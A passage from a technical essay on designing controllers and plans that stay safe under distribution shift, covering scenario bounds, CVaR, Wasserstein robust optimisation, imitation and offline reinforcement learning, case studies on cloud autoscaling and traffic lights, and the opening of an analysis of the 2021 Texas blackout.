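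The draw could still be unlucky. *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Robust Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2007) bounds the chance of getting a plan whose probability of failure exceeds ε. That chance is at most the probability of getting fewer than n heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For n = 1 this is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the formula behind the rule of three. The bound is exact for some problems, so no tighter bound holds in general.

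A simpler condition, which *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses, is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + n)

where β is the accepted chance of an unlucky draw. For a violation rate of 1%, ten decision variables and β of one in a million, this gives 200 × (13.8 + 10), or 4,764 scenarios. (The coin-toss bound needs only about 3,260.) Extra confidence is cheap, since going from one in a thousand to one in a million adds about 1,400 scenarios. A violation rate of 0.1% needs ten times as many. A plan with 1,000 variables needs about 203,000 scenarios even at 1%, which is 555 years of daily records. The scenarios then have to come from a simulator, and the guarantee applies to the simulator's distribution.

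The guarantee holds only for the distribution that the designer sampled, and the scenarios must be independent draws from it. On the grid whose customers switched to electric heating, for example, a 3.5 GW reserve that failed in 1% of hours before the switch would fail in 8% afterwards. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), which plans how a car park can use parked electric cars as a battery, makes the more general point that it is extremely hard to prove anything without assuming some link between the training distribution and the later one.

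A plan can also satisfy every scenario and have no margin. Crespo, Slagel and Kenny (2024), in *A Scenario-based Approach to Robust Control Design*, tuned the nine gains of a feedback controller on 100 versions of an uncertain plant. Each version had to be stable and keep its response and control signal within limits. The first controller met these requirements on all 100, but an arbitrarily small change to the version that constrained the design would have broken one of them. When they let the optimiser ignore the four versions that were hardest to satisfy, the objective being minimised fell by 48%.

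They then designed a controller that also had to pass on four close variants of each version. It withstood all the changes they had planned for, but came closer than the first controller to failing under changes in some other directions. Surprisingly, its cost was also 18% lower. A controller that passes the harder test also passes the easier one, so the first search must have missed the best controller. A search can do so because the problem is not convex, which also means the bounds above do not cover it.

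### Counting the size of the failure

A chance constraint limits how often failures happen but not how bad they are. The lean schedule costs 100 on an ordinary day and 5,000 on a severe one. If the constraint allows the cost to exceed 200 on at most 1% of days, the schedule meets it whenever severe days are rarer than that, and would still meet it if a severe day cost five million.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean loss in the worst share α of cases. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that it can be found by minimising over one extra number t:

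CVaR = minimum over t of t + (1/α) × E[max(L − t, 0)]

Here L is the loss, and the best t is the level that L exceeds with probability α. The second term adds the average excess over that level in the worst cases. If the loss is convex in the decision, the designer can minimise over t and the decision together. If the loss is also linear in the decision and the expectation is taken over recorded data, the problem is still a linear programme.

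Suppose one day in 2,000 is severe, and the cautious schedule costs 103 on an ordinary day and 1,000 on a severe one. The expected cost is 102.5 for the lean schedule and 103.4 for the cautious one, so minimising the average selects the lean schedule. The CVaR for the worst 1% of days is 100 + 100 × 4,900/2,000 = 345 for the lean schedule and 148 for the cautious one, so minimising CVaR selects the cautious schedule. If the record contains no severe day, both measures are 100 for the lean schedule and 103 for the cautious one, and minimising either selects the lean schedule.

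The operator who paid $10 per megawatt of reserve and $10,000 per missing megawatt was already minimising a CVaR. The expected cost was

10r + 10,000 × E[max(X − r, 0)] = 10 × (r + 1,000 × E[max(X − r, 0)])

which, at the best r, is ten times the CVaR of the forecast error X for the worst 0.1% of days. Under the bell curve that CVaR is 337 MW, and under the heavy-tailed distribution it is 890 MW. CVaR therefore did nothing to protect the operator from assuming the wrong tail.

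### Reweighting the days on record

CVaR has a second interpretation. It is the highest expected loss that anyone can produce by making some outcomes more likely and others less, if no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as before. Distributionally robust optimisation generalises this idea. The designer states an ambiguity set 𝒫 of distributions and solves

minimise over x the maximum over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[cost(x, w)]

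Most such sets contain every distribution within some distance, called the radius, of a central one. The centre is often the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N recorded cases a probability of 1/N. The method returns a decision and the highest expected cost of that decision over all distributions in the set. If the true distribution is in the set, the decision's true expected cost can't be higher than this.

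One common measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a central distribution with probabilities pᵢ and an alternative with probabilities qᵢ, it is

q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + …

If severe days make up one day in 2,000 of the record, a radius of 0.01 lets their probability rise to about one in 160. But if the record has no severe day, giving one any positive probability makes the KL divergence infinite, so its probability stays at zero however large the radius is. KL sets around a record only change the weights of the cases in it, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains.

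When the true distribution is continuous, it spreads its probability over values that no finite record covers. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that a KL set around the record then has zero probability of containing the true distribution. A KL set around a smooth distribution, such as a fitted bell curve, avoids this problem because the curve gives every value some probability, but the designer then relies on the curve's shape far beyond the data.

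### Moving probability to days nobody has seen

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of sand. It is the least work needed to turn one pile into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves:

W(P, Q) = minimum over transport plans π of the sum of π(w, w′) × d(w, w′)

π(w, w′) is the probability moved from w to w′, and d is a distance between conditions that the designer chooses. Moving probability to an unseen condition now has a finite price. If that condition is at least d away from everything on record, a set of radius ρ can give it a probability of at most

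ρ/d

Suppose the coldest day on record was −10 °C. With a radius of 0.2 degrees, the set includes distributions in which 1% of days are at −30 °C, because 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. It also includes the distribution in which every day is 0.2 degrees colder. No choice of radius helps if the cost function leaves out the effect of a freeze on the gas pipeline, because the plan then looks fine even at −30 °C.

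*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar ratio to predict where a plant's state can go. It estimates a region from sampled trajectories and makes it large enough to contain each one even if it deviates by up to R. If the distribution shifts by ρ, the bound on the chance of leaving the region gains a term that depends on ρ/R. A designer can therefore guard against a larger shift by allowing for larger deviations, but this makes the region larger.

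Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2020), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, compared the methods on a small supply network. Goods pass through three intermediate nodes that occasionally fail, and the planner chooses the capacity of each link before knowing which will fail. Each unit of unmet demand costs 1,000. Averaging over the recorded cases required at least 1,000 cases to get within 5% of the best cost. Optimising against a Wasserstein set with a radius of only 0.001 gave much better results with the same data, and the results varied less from sample to sample. They measured distance by the number of nodes whose status differs, so this radius allows a 0.1% chance that a given node fails even if the record contains no failures.

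The results depended heavily on the choice of distance. When any two different outcomes counted as equally far apart, the robust plan was never better than plain averaging, whatever the radius. The worst distribution then moves all its probability to the failure of all three nodes. No amount of capacity helps in that case, so the planner has no reason to build backup links. On larger problems in power flow and network design, the Wasserstein method improved on averaging and on ordinary robust optimisation by up to 20%.

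Including unseen events in the set does not guarantee a more cautious decision. Suppose the cost changes by at most L for each unit of distance that the disturbance moves. Then

worst expected cost ≤ expected cost under the central distribution + ρL

In the reserve problem, each further megawatt of forecast error costs up to $10,000, so L is 10,000 whatever reserve the operator holds. If errors have no upper limit, a radius of 1 MW adds exactly $10,000 a day to the worst expected cost for every reserve, so the best reserve stays the same. To get a larger reserve, the operator can put an upper limit on the error or use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is based on squared distances and so penalises long moves more heavily.

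### Who chooses the radius?

In theory, the designer can make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with a confidence of 1 − β. When there are m possible outcomes and the largest distance between two of them is D, Subramanyam and colleagues prove that this radius is enough:

ρ = D√((m ln(N + 1) + ln(1/β))/(2N))

The supply network has eight outcomes, and D is 3. With 1,000 records and 95% confidence, the formula gives a radius of 0.51, about 500 times the one that worked well in their example. A set this large includes distributions in which all three nodes fail with 17% probability. With 20 nodes there are about a million outcomes, and the radius is so large that the set contains every possible distribution. An older formula, which does not depend on the number of outcomes, gives a radius that shrinks only as N^(−1/M) for M uncertain quantities. When M is 10, halving the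 radius takes 1,024 times as much data.

Designers therefore usually pick the radius by cross-validation. They set aside part of the record, optimise on the rest with several radii, and keep the radius whose decisions do best on the part they set aside. This works well against ordinary sampling error. But if the record contains no severe day, the lean schedule beats the cautious one by 3 on every day set aside, so cross-validation favours a radius small enough to select the lean schedule.

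Conformal prediction is a more recent way to set the size from data. The designer takes N cases that played no part in fitting the model, records how wrong the model was on each, and sorts these errors. The size of the set is the error at position

(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 200 cases and α = 5%, this is the 191st smallest error. A new case then falls inside the set with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the shape of the distribution. The only assumption is that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any order of the cases is equally likely. Covering rarer errors requires more cases. With 200 cases, the smallest possible α is 1/201, about 0.5%, and 99.9% coverage requires at least 999.

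Exchangeability fails when conditions change. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) restores the guarantee by assuming that the old distribution can be turned into the new one without moving any probability mass farther than η. The designer then adds η to the conformal threshold. The designer can calculate the original threshold from the record, but can estimate η from it only if similar changes have already happened.

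So calibration on past data brings back the original problem, because it measures only how much a sample differs from the distribution it came from. The designer also needs to know how much that distribution will change, and has to estimate this from physics, records of other places or judgement. The ratio ρ/d helps turn a judgement into a radius. For example, a planner who wants to allow for a 0.1% chance of a day 20 degrees colder than any on record needs a radius of at least 0.02 degrees. If that is the only event the planner has in mind, adding it to the scenarios is simpler.

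### When the robust controller is still linear

For controllers, the clearest results concern LQG, where the noise distribution affects the estimator. LQR doesn't need this protection because independent noise that averages zero leaves its gain unchanged. In *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2023) considered every noise distribution within a fixed 2-Wasserstein distance of a bell curve. They proved that the best policy is still linear in the measurements, even though the set includes many distributions that are not bell curves, and that the worst distribution is itself a bell curve.

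Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, extended the result to KL divergence and several other distances, and to noise that may have a nonzero mean. The worst distribution has larger variances rather than a constant bias, because the controller can anticipate and cancel a bias. The robust controller is the ordinary LQG controller for that noisier distribution. The proofs assume that the designer knows the plant's matrices exactly, that no constraints apply and that noise at different times is uncorrelated.

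One recommended rule of thumb is to increase the assumed noise and solve the ordinary problem. But multiplying all the variances by the same factor leaves the controller unchanged, because the steady-state estimator depends only on how strong the disturbances are relative to the sensor noise.

The effect can be modest. In one example, a plant keeps its state from one step to the next, apart from a disturbance with standard deviation 2, and the sensor noise has standard deviation 1. A radius of 0.5 for each raises these to 2.5 and 1.5 in the worst case, which lowers the estimator's gain from 0.83 to 0.78. The robust estimator's error variance is 1.7% higher than the original estimator's if the original figures are right, and 1.4% lower if the worst case is true.

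In their simulations, robust policies greatly reduced the worst expected cost as the radius grew, and barely raised the expected cost when the central distribution was correct. But they ran this comparison on ten random examples with two states and two time steps, and the plants were so stable that a disturbance shrinks about tenfold at each step without any control. A fragile plant would be a harder test. The robust policy is still an LQG controller, so it has no guaranteed stability margin.

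### Guarantees for learned and adaptive controllers

PAC-Bayes theory bounds how much worse a learned rule will do on new cases than on its training cases. It covers rules drawn at random from a distribution that training produces. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, added protection against a shift in the disturbances. Averaged over the controllers K that training might produce, their bound is

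expected cost ≤ average training cost + ρL(K) + a term for limited data

L(K) measures how strongly the closed loop amplifies disturbances. It depends on the design, unlike the L in the reserve problem, so minimising the bound favours controllers that amplify disturbances less.

The guarantee requires independent training runs and light-tailed losses. The version that a computer can optimise also requires a known, linear plant and a cost that grows in proportion to the disturbance rather than to its square. Herceg and Antunes tested it in simulation on a simple plant with a position and a speed, over ten steps. They used a radius of 0.08, a little less than the typical size of a whole run's disturbance, which is 0.02 × √22 = 0.094. When they shifted the average disturbance, the cost exceeded the ordinary bound at every training size but stayed below the robust one. The robust controller also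 had a lower cost. However, they had chosen a shift within the radius, so the robust bound was certain to hold if its other conditions did, and the experiment could not show whether 0.08 would be enough for a real plant.

In *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems*, Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2024) used conformal prediction to choose the size of an uncertainty set for the plant. A neural network predicts the matrices A and B from an engineering design, such as the shape of a wing. The conformal threshold sets how far the true matrices may lie from the prediction, and the controller minimises the worst LQR cost within that distance. For each of five systems, they used 1,000 simulated designs, 200 of them for calibration, and tested on another 1,000.

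The table compares their method with H-infinity control at one standard setting. Extra cost is the median increase over the best controller for the true plant, excluding all cases in which the loop was unstable.

| System | Unstable, conformal | Unstable, H-infinity | Extra cost, conformal | Extra cost, H-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 26.7% | 89.1% | 0.1% | not reported |
| Load positioning | 7.2% | 39.8% | 0.1% | 22.9% |
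| Rotating pendulum | 66.6% | 67.3% | 14.6% | 10.6% |
| DC microgrid | 40.7% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Nuclear plant | 55.5% | 53.4% | 24.1% | 553% |

The conformal method did best on the first two systems. On the microgrid, H-infinity control was unstable far less often at almost the same extra cost. Engineers would not accept a controller that fails on two thirds of pendulums, and the theory does not predict such a result. A controller that stabilises every plant in the set should fail only when the true plant lies outside it, and Patel and colleagues report that their sets contained the true plant about as often as intended. More likely, the search produced controllers that did not stabilise the whole set. They acknowledge that there is no known efficient way to enforce stability across the set, but they expected this not to matter in practice. The experiment also did not test a shift in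 distribution, because the test designs came from the same distribution as the calibration designs.

The controller in *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) instead adapts while it runs, estimating the effect of whatever the model left out and counteracting it. This is meant to keep the distribution of the real plant's state within a known Wasserstein distance, or radius, of the distribution the model predicts. The controller then enforces the radius, and a planner can use it to keep a robot clear of obstacles. The method still needs a model of the known part of the plant and its randomness. An older form of this adaptive control, without the guarantees about distributions, has flown on a Learjet and on a NASA scale model of an airliner.

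### Is this too cautious?

Researchers on distributional robustness often argue that worst-case designs give up too much performance. Taşkesen and colleagues call H-infinity controllers overly conservative, and Gahlawat and colleagues say the same of methods that only assume a bound on the disturbance. Kargin (2025), in *Reliable Autonomy Under Uncertainty*, presents distributional robustness as a compromise between the average and the worst case, with the balance set by the radius of the set of distributions. At a radius of zero, the designer optimises for the average over the record. Once the radius exceeds the largest distance between outcomes, the problem becomes ordinary robust optimisation.

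Critics can make the same complaint about distributional robustness when the designer takes the radius from a theorem. Few planners would pay to prepare for a 17% chance that every node in a network fails. The small losses in the published simulations are encouraging, but they come from small, well-behaved examples. The shape of the set matters as well as its size. In the numerical tests in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), Wasserstein sets produced more realistic worst cases than the divergence-based sets tested, so the designer was less likely to guard against an implausible one.

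Sometimes a designer can judge whether caution is worthwhile without choosing a radius. The cautious schedule is worth having if severe days are more common than about one in 1,330, and ten years without a severe day cannot rule that out. The designer only needs a reason to believe that the frequency is above or below that threshold, not its exact value.

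## How learned policies fail outside their training conditions

A learned policy can cause its own distribution shift, even when nothing outside the system changes, because its actions affect which states the system reaches. For example, a network that steers slightly worse than the human driver it learned from drifts towards the kerb, where the driver never went and the training data contain no examples.

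### How imitation errors build up

Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. It acts five times a second, so a one-minute drive has T = 300 steps. At each step, it picks a wrong action with probability ε = 1 in 10,000 if the car is in a state the driver visited. In the worst case, a single wrong action takes the car into a state the driver never visited, and every later action is wrong.

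The chance of making an error at some point in the drive is at most Tε, and that error can spoil at most T steps. Therefore

expected number of bad steps ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

If the first error is about equally likely at any step, it comes halfway through the drive on average, so the expected number of bad steps is about T²ε/2. That is 4.5 in a one-minute drive and 18 in a two-minute drive. If the car instead got back on course within five steps of each error, the figures would be 0.15 and 0.3.

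Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems really do show this quadratic growth. Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The designer trains a policy on the expert's recordings, lets it control the plant, and asks the expert what the right action would have been in each state it reached. The designer adds these answers to the data, retrains the policy and repeats. Under some assumptions about the learning method, and after enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

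extra cost ≤ uTε′ + a constant

ε′ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on all the states collected, and u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road u is small, but on a mountain road without a barrier even the expert cannot undo a wrong turn, so u can be as large as T and the quadratic growth returns.

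Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy that imitated a person's laps kept falling off, and training on more laps did not help because they were all similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, while policies trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck.

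The main drawback is the time required from the expert. *Physical AI* (2026) describes variants in which a robot asks for help only in states that look new or risky. These variants work only as well as the robot recognises such states. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that when control keeps switching between the policy and a person, the plant oscillates and the person struggles to give useful corrections. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, widen the training data's coverage with less expert time by adding demonstrations from novices and giving more weight to those that resemble the expert's.

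If the expert is an MPC, labelling requires only computing time. The designer can also tighten the MPC's constraints enough to absorb the imitator's errors, one of the safeguards that Schoellig and colleagues list. But DAgger adds only states that the policy reaches during training. If all training takes place on a dry road, the data will include the policy's mistakes there but no examples from ice.

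### Long tasks can also reveal bad policies

The quadratic growth is a worst case, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain imitation can often avoid it. Suppose the designer chooses among a million candidate policies, one of which is exactly the expert's. A candidate that departs from the expert at some point in a fraction p of drives will match all of n recorded drives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula behind the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the recordings rule out every candidate whose p is above

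ln(1,000,000/0.05)/n

With 1,000 recorded drives this is 1.7%, regardless of their length. A longer drive allows more mistakes, but recording it is also more likely to expose a bad candidate. A departure spoils at most T steps, so the expected harm grows in proportion to T rather than T².

Foster and colleagues tested how an imitator's shortfall relative to the expert changes with task length, using a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As a share of total reward, the shortfall did not grow on longer tasks, and in the game it shrank slightly. They also prove that querying the expert as DAgger does cannot improve on imitation without such queries unless further assumptions hold, although they expect it to help in practice.

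### Small errors in continuous actions

The argument above requires a candidate that matches the expert exactly. That is realistic when choosing among a few buttons, but a steering angle is a continuous number, and a fitted network will almost always get it slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such small errors can grow exponentially, even on a stable plant.

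Suppose a robot arm's deviation d from the demonstrated path shrinks by 10% per step if the policy ignores it. The deviation is always zero in the demonstrations, so they contain no information about how to respond to one. If the fitted network happens to add 0.15d, the deviation becomes 0.9d + 0.15d = 1.05d and grows by 5% per step. An error of 0.1 mm reaches 13 mm after 100 steps and 1.7 m after 200.

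Here the network could simply ignore deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a harder family of problems, in which the demonstrations fit two different plants. Each expert's policy stabilises its own plant but not the other one, and a policy that ignored deviations would be stable on both but would not reproduce the expert's actions. Suppose a learning method returns a smooth policy that reacts only to the current state, with no randomness or only constant noise. Then for some problem in the family, its error in use is at least proportional to

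1.05ᴴ × ε

up to a fixed cap, where H is the number of steps and ε is the error achievable on the expert's own states. If the plant itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

The problem goes away if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, spread them by adding random noise to the expert's actions as the plant carries them out, while recording the actions the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. They also keep some noise-free demonstrations, because noise shifts the average path. In their theory, one round of data collection is enough, and on a simulated running robot the method did about as well as more elaborate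 ones that repeatedly consult the expert.

In action chunking, the policy plans several actions and carries them all out before it measures the state again. A stable plant's own dynamics shrink the errors between measurements. This does not work on an unstable plant, and chunking delays the response to a sudden disturbance.

Chunking is popular in robotics, but Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, doubt that compounding errors are the main reason it helps. Human demonstrators remember what they were doing, while many policies see only the latest one or two camera frames. When the expert was a program that used only the current state, policies that reacted at every step generally did best. On a furniture-assembly task, changing the expert affected the best chunk length much more than measures against compounding errors did, including a version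 of DAgger. Zeng and colleagues trained on at least 200 demonstrations per task, and suggest that a shortage of data may have inflated the compounding errors in earlier experiments. Errors could therefore grow exponentially, but this is perhaps not the usual problem for a robot trained on plenty of good demonstrations.

### Learning from a fixed log

Imitation rarely does better than the expert. Offline RL tries to, by working out from a fixed log which actions lead to high rewards. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s:

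Q(s, a) = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The last term assumes that the policy will then take the action with the highest estimated value. If the log contains no example of an action in state s′, no data correct that action's estimate, and the maximum will select it whenever its estimate happens to be the highest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this as the source of overestimation.

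The optimiser's curse recurs at every step. With ten equally good actions and independent errors, each step adds 1.54 standard errors to the overestimate carried back from the next step, so the estimate at the first step of a 20-step task is 31 standard errors too high. A policy trained on a fixed log keeps this error because it cannot try the overrated action, collect less reward than predicted and correct the estimate, as it would when training by trial and error.

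The log can also mislead about actions that it does contain. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) gives the case of a poor course of action that happened to earn a large reward when somebody tried it. The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty Γ(s, a), which is large where the log has few examples:

Q(s, a) = r + expected value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

Suppose the log contains 1,000 trials of action A with an average reward of 10, and four trials of action B with an average of 12. The reward of a single trial has a standard deviation of 4. Subtracting two standard errors from each average gives 9.7 for A and 8 for B, so the policy chooses A. It would have chosen B if B had averaged 12 over 13 trials.

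If B is really better, the policy gives up 2 units of reward every time, and it cannot discover the mistake from its own experience because it never tries B. A popular version of this approach, introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), lowers the estimated values of actions outside the log. According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), this method tends to underestimate values too much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes implementations that automatically adjust the strength of the penalty to keep the estimates from becoming uselessly low.

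Pessimism can work with a log that omits bad actions, because its guarantee depends on how well the log covers the states and actions of the best policy. But this helps little in a rare event. A pessimistic policy can avoid steering the plant into unfamiliar states. If a storm puts the plant in one anyway, the log has few examples of any available action there, so all the penalties are large and give little guidance on which action to take.

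### Fitting to a simulator's quirks

Trial and error on a real robot is slow and breaks things, so engineers usually train RL policies in a simulator. The policy can then depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. If a simulated foot never slips, for example, training may produce a gait that needs perfect grip. Recht, in *Reticulating Splines* (2026), calls fitting to a simulator's quirks a major danger even for linear systems.

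A more detailed model does not necessarily solve this. Recht mentions a driving study in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car worked as well as a more accurate one. The model has to be accurate where errors would affect control, and designers usually cannot know in advance where that is.

Records from the real robot may not be enough to identify its dynamics, because the robot normally runs under an existing controller. Suppose a deviation x follows xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ, where u is the control action, and the existing controller applies u = −0.3x. If a = 1.1 and b = 1, the deviation shrinks to 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8 of its size at each step. If a = 1.7 and b = 3, it shrinks to 1.7 − 0.9 = 0.8 of its size, so the two systems produce identical records. A designer who simulates the first system will find that u = −1.1x removes any deviation in one step. On the second system, the same policy multiplies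 the deviation by −1.6 at each step, so it grows until the robot goes out of control. Telling the two systems apart requires varying the action independently of the state.

A common remedy is domain randomisation, which Recht calls domain adaptation. The designer draws new simulator parameters for each training run and looks for a policy that does well on average across them. The random factors that widened the stability margin on Doyle's plant are a simple example of this method.

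The protection from randomisation depends on the range. With a fixed at 1.1 and b drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5, the k in u = −kx that minimises the average squared deviation after one step is 1.02. This controller is stable up to b = 2.1, hardly better than the 1.9 achieved without randomisation. Widening the range to 0.5 to 3 gives k = 0.54, which is stable up to b = 3.9 and also works on the plant with a = 1.7 and b = 3. A motor four times as strong as expected would still make the robot unstable. The wider range also slows the response, leaving 56% of a deviation after one step on the plant with b = 1.

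The designer has to choose each parameter's range and the probabilities within it, and Recht asks what it would mean to have the right distribution for the friction of a floor. Drawing each parameter separately can also miss a dangerous combination. Designers can search for hard settings and train more on those, which makes the policy more cautious. The policy can also keep learning in use, as in *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (Lemmel, Resch and colleagues, 2026).

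### A test on cloud servers

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, measured how well RL policies handle new conditions when deciding how many copies of a web service to run. Each copy costs money, but with too few the service becomes slow or returns errors, which counts as a violation. The team trained six RL algorithms in a simulator on traffic that drifted randomly between 30 and 250 requests a minute, then tested them on five other traffic patterns without retraining. They compared the algorithms with a standard rule that adds or removes copies to keep processor use near 70%.

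The table shows average violations over five runs for the rule and two of the RL algorithms, PPO and SAC. The steady patterns are constant traffic, a regular cycle and a gradual rise.

| Controller | Training traffic | Three steady patterns | Bursty | Flash | Extra cost, bursty | Extra cost, flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 10.8 | 0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | – | – |
| PPO | 12.6 | 0 | 13.7 | 19.1 | 24% | 43% |
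| SAC | 1.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 18.9 | 48% | 86% |

PPO had no violations on three traffic patterns that were not in its training. All three stay within the range of the training traffic and change gradually, so each moment resembles something in training. In the flash pattern, by contrast, traffic jumps from 80 to 240 requests a minute and later drops back. Those levels are also within the training range, but the speed of the change is new.

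Zhang, Sun and colleagues conclude that PPO failed to extrapolate to bursty and flash traffic. For bursty traffic this is doubtful, because PPO had 13.7 violations, barely more than the 12.6 it had on its training traffic. The flash results are too noisy to rank the three controllers. Across the five training runs, the standard deviation of violations was 17.8 for PPO and 24.6 for SAC. According to the paper's abstract, the rule did worse than the best RL agents on flash traffic, but in the detailed results it had fewer violations than any of them.

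The difference was clearest on bursty traffic, where PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule and SAC had 73% fewer. Both also ran more copies. Zhang, Sun and colleagues credit RL with learning to add capacity before it is needed, but the policies may just have kept more spare capacity. Their training reward penalised one violation as much as running 100 copies for one step, so adding a copy improved the expected reward if it had more than a 1% chance of preventing a violation in that step. The rule does not optimise this reward. A fairer test would lower the rule's 70% target until the rule cost as much to run as PPO, and then compare violations.

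Policies trained with two other algorithms, TD3 and DDPG, were much worse, with hundreds of violations even on the training traffic. DDPG always ended up running a single copy, which made it the cheapest controller. Zhang, Sun and colleagues blame a poor match between algorithms that output continuous numbers and a task that needs whole numbers, and acknowledge that short training may have contributed.

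### A test on traffic lights

In *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, Taschin and Tonguz (2025) examined whether a controller performs worse as traffic moves away from the case it was designed for. They simulated one junction in 20 scenarios, each with 4,000 vehicles an hour but a different mix of turns. For each scenario, they trained an RL controller and calibrated a conventional one, which adjusts its green lights in response to sensors. They then tested every controller in all 20 scenarios, giving 400 tests for each type of controller.

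To measure the distance between two scenarios, they counted the vehicles making each turn in every five-minute interval. If the counts are A and B, the interval adds one to the distance when

|A − B|/√(A + B) > 5

For example, 50 vehicles against 10 gives 5.2, which counts as a difference, while 40 against 10 gives 4.2, which does not.

Average travel time rose with distance for both types of controller, and fewer vehicles got through the junction. Distance generally predicted travel time better for the RL controller. Taschin and Tonguz suggest that learned controllers deteriorate more sharply because they are optimised for one distribution, while conventional ones are tuned to broad traffic patterns.

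That may be right, but a stronger correlation does not show it. Correlation measures how closely the results follow a line, not how steep the line is. If one controller loses exactly one second per unit of distance and another loses about ten with a lot of scatter, the first has the stronger correlation but the second does much worse in unfamiliar traffic. Taschin and Tonguz also plot raw travel time. A scenario in which most drivers turn left may be slow under any controller and also far from most other scenarios, which would produce a correlation even if no controller were badly matched to its traffic. Their 400 tests allow a better comparison, using each controller's travel time minus that of the controller designed for the scenario being tested.

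Neither simulation shows that learned policies generally lose more performance than rules when conditions change. The cloud-server rule was not trained on any traffic, yet it had more violations than PPO during bursts. Its 70% target leaves a fixed margin for unexpected load, and the bursts exceeded that margin.

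## Failures in power grids, airlines and house buying

In a simulation, an engineer can change the traffic and keep everything else fixed. Bad weather, broken equipment, wrong forecasts and management decisions tend to coincide when a real system fails, and investigators have to separate their effects afterwards. Investigators did this in detail for two blackouts, in Texas in 2021 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Company filings and public testimony describe two business failures, at Southwest Airlines and at the house-buying arm of the property website Zillow.

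### Texas, February 2021

Before each winter, ERCOT assessed whether it would have enough generation at peak demand. It added up the capacity it expected to have, which was 82.5 GW for the winter of 2020–21. It then subtracted a demand forecast and an allowance for plants out of service. The official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central* (2021), sets these figures beside what happened. (FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.)

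| | ERCOT's normal case | ERCOT's most severe case | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 57.7 GW | 67.2 GW | 76.8 GW (estimate without power cuts) |
| Capacity out of service | 8.6 GW | 14.0 GW | 34 GW (average over two days) |
| Spare capacity | 16.2 GW | 1.4 GW | none, and cuts of up to 20 GW |

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them because of the outages.

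The 8.6 GW was an average over weekday mornings in the three previous winters, and the 14 GW was the 95th percentile of expected outages. If ERCOT took that percentile from the same three winters, only about ten mornings had higher outages. ERCOT also considered a day with little wind, which would remove another 5.3 GW, but never combined it with extreme demand and extreme outages. Combining all three would have shown a shortage of 3.9 GW.

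Either error alone would have caused power cuts. If only 14 GW of supply had been out in February 2021, Texas would still have been about 8 GW short. If demand had instead been only the 67.2 GW in ERCOT's severe case, the actual outages would have left the state about 19 GW short. The same arithmetic with both errors gives a shortage of 28 GW, but operators never cut more than 20 GW, so these figures are rough. Even so, the loss of supply was clearly the larger problem.

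The fuel supply was among the first to fail. From about 7 February, gas wells froze or their owners shut them to protect equipment. Ice then formed on wind turbine blades, but ERCOT had enough generation to get through that week. Late on 14 February, when it was much colder, plants began to fail faster than operators could compensate.

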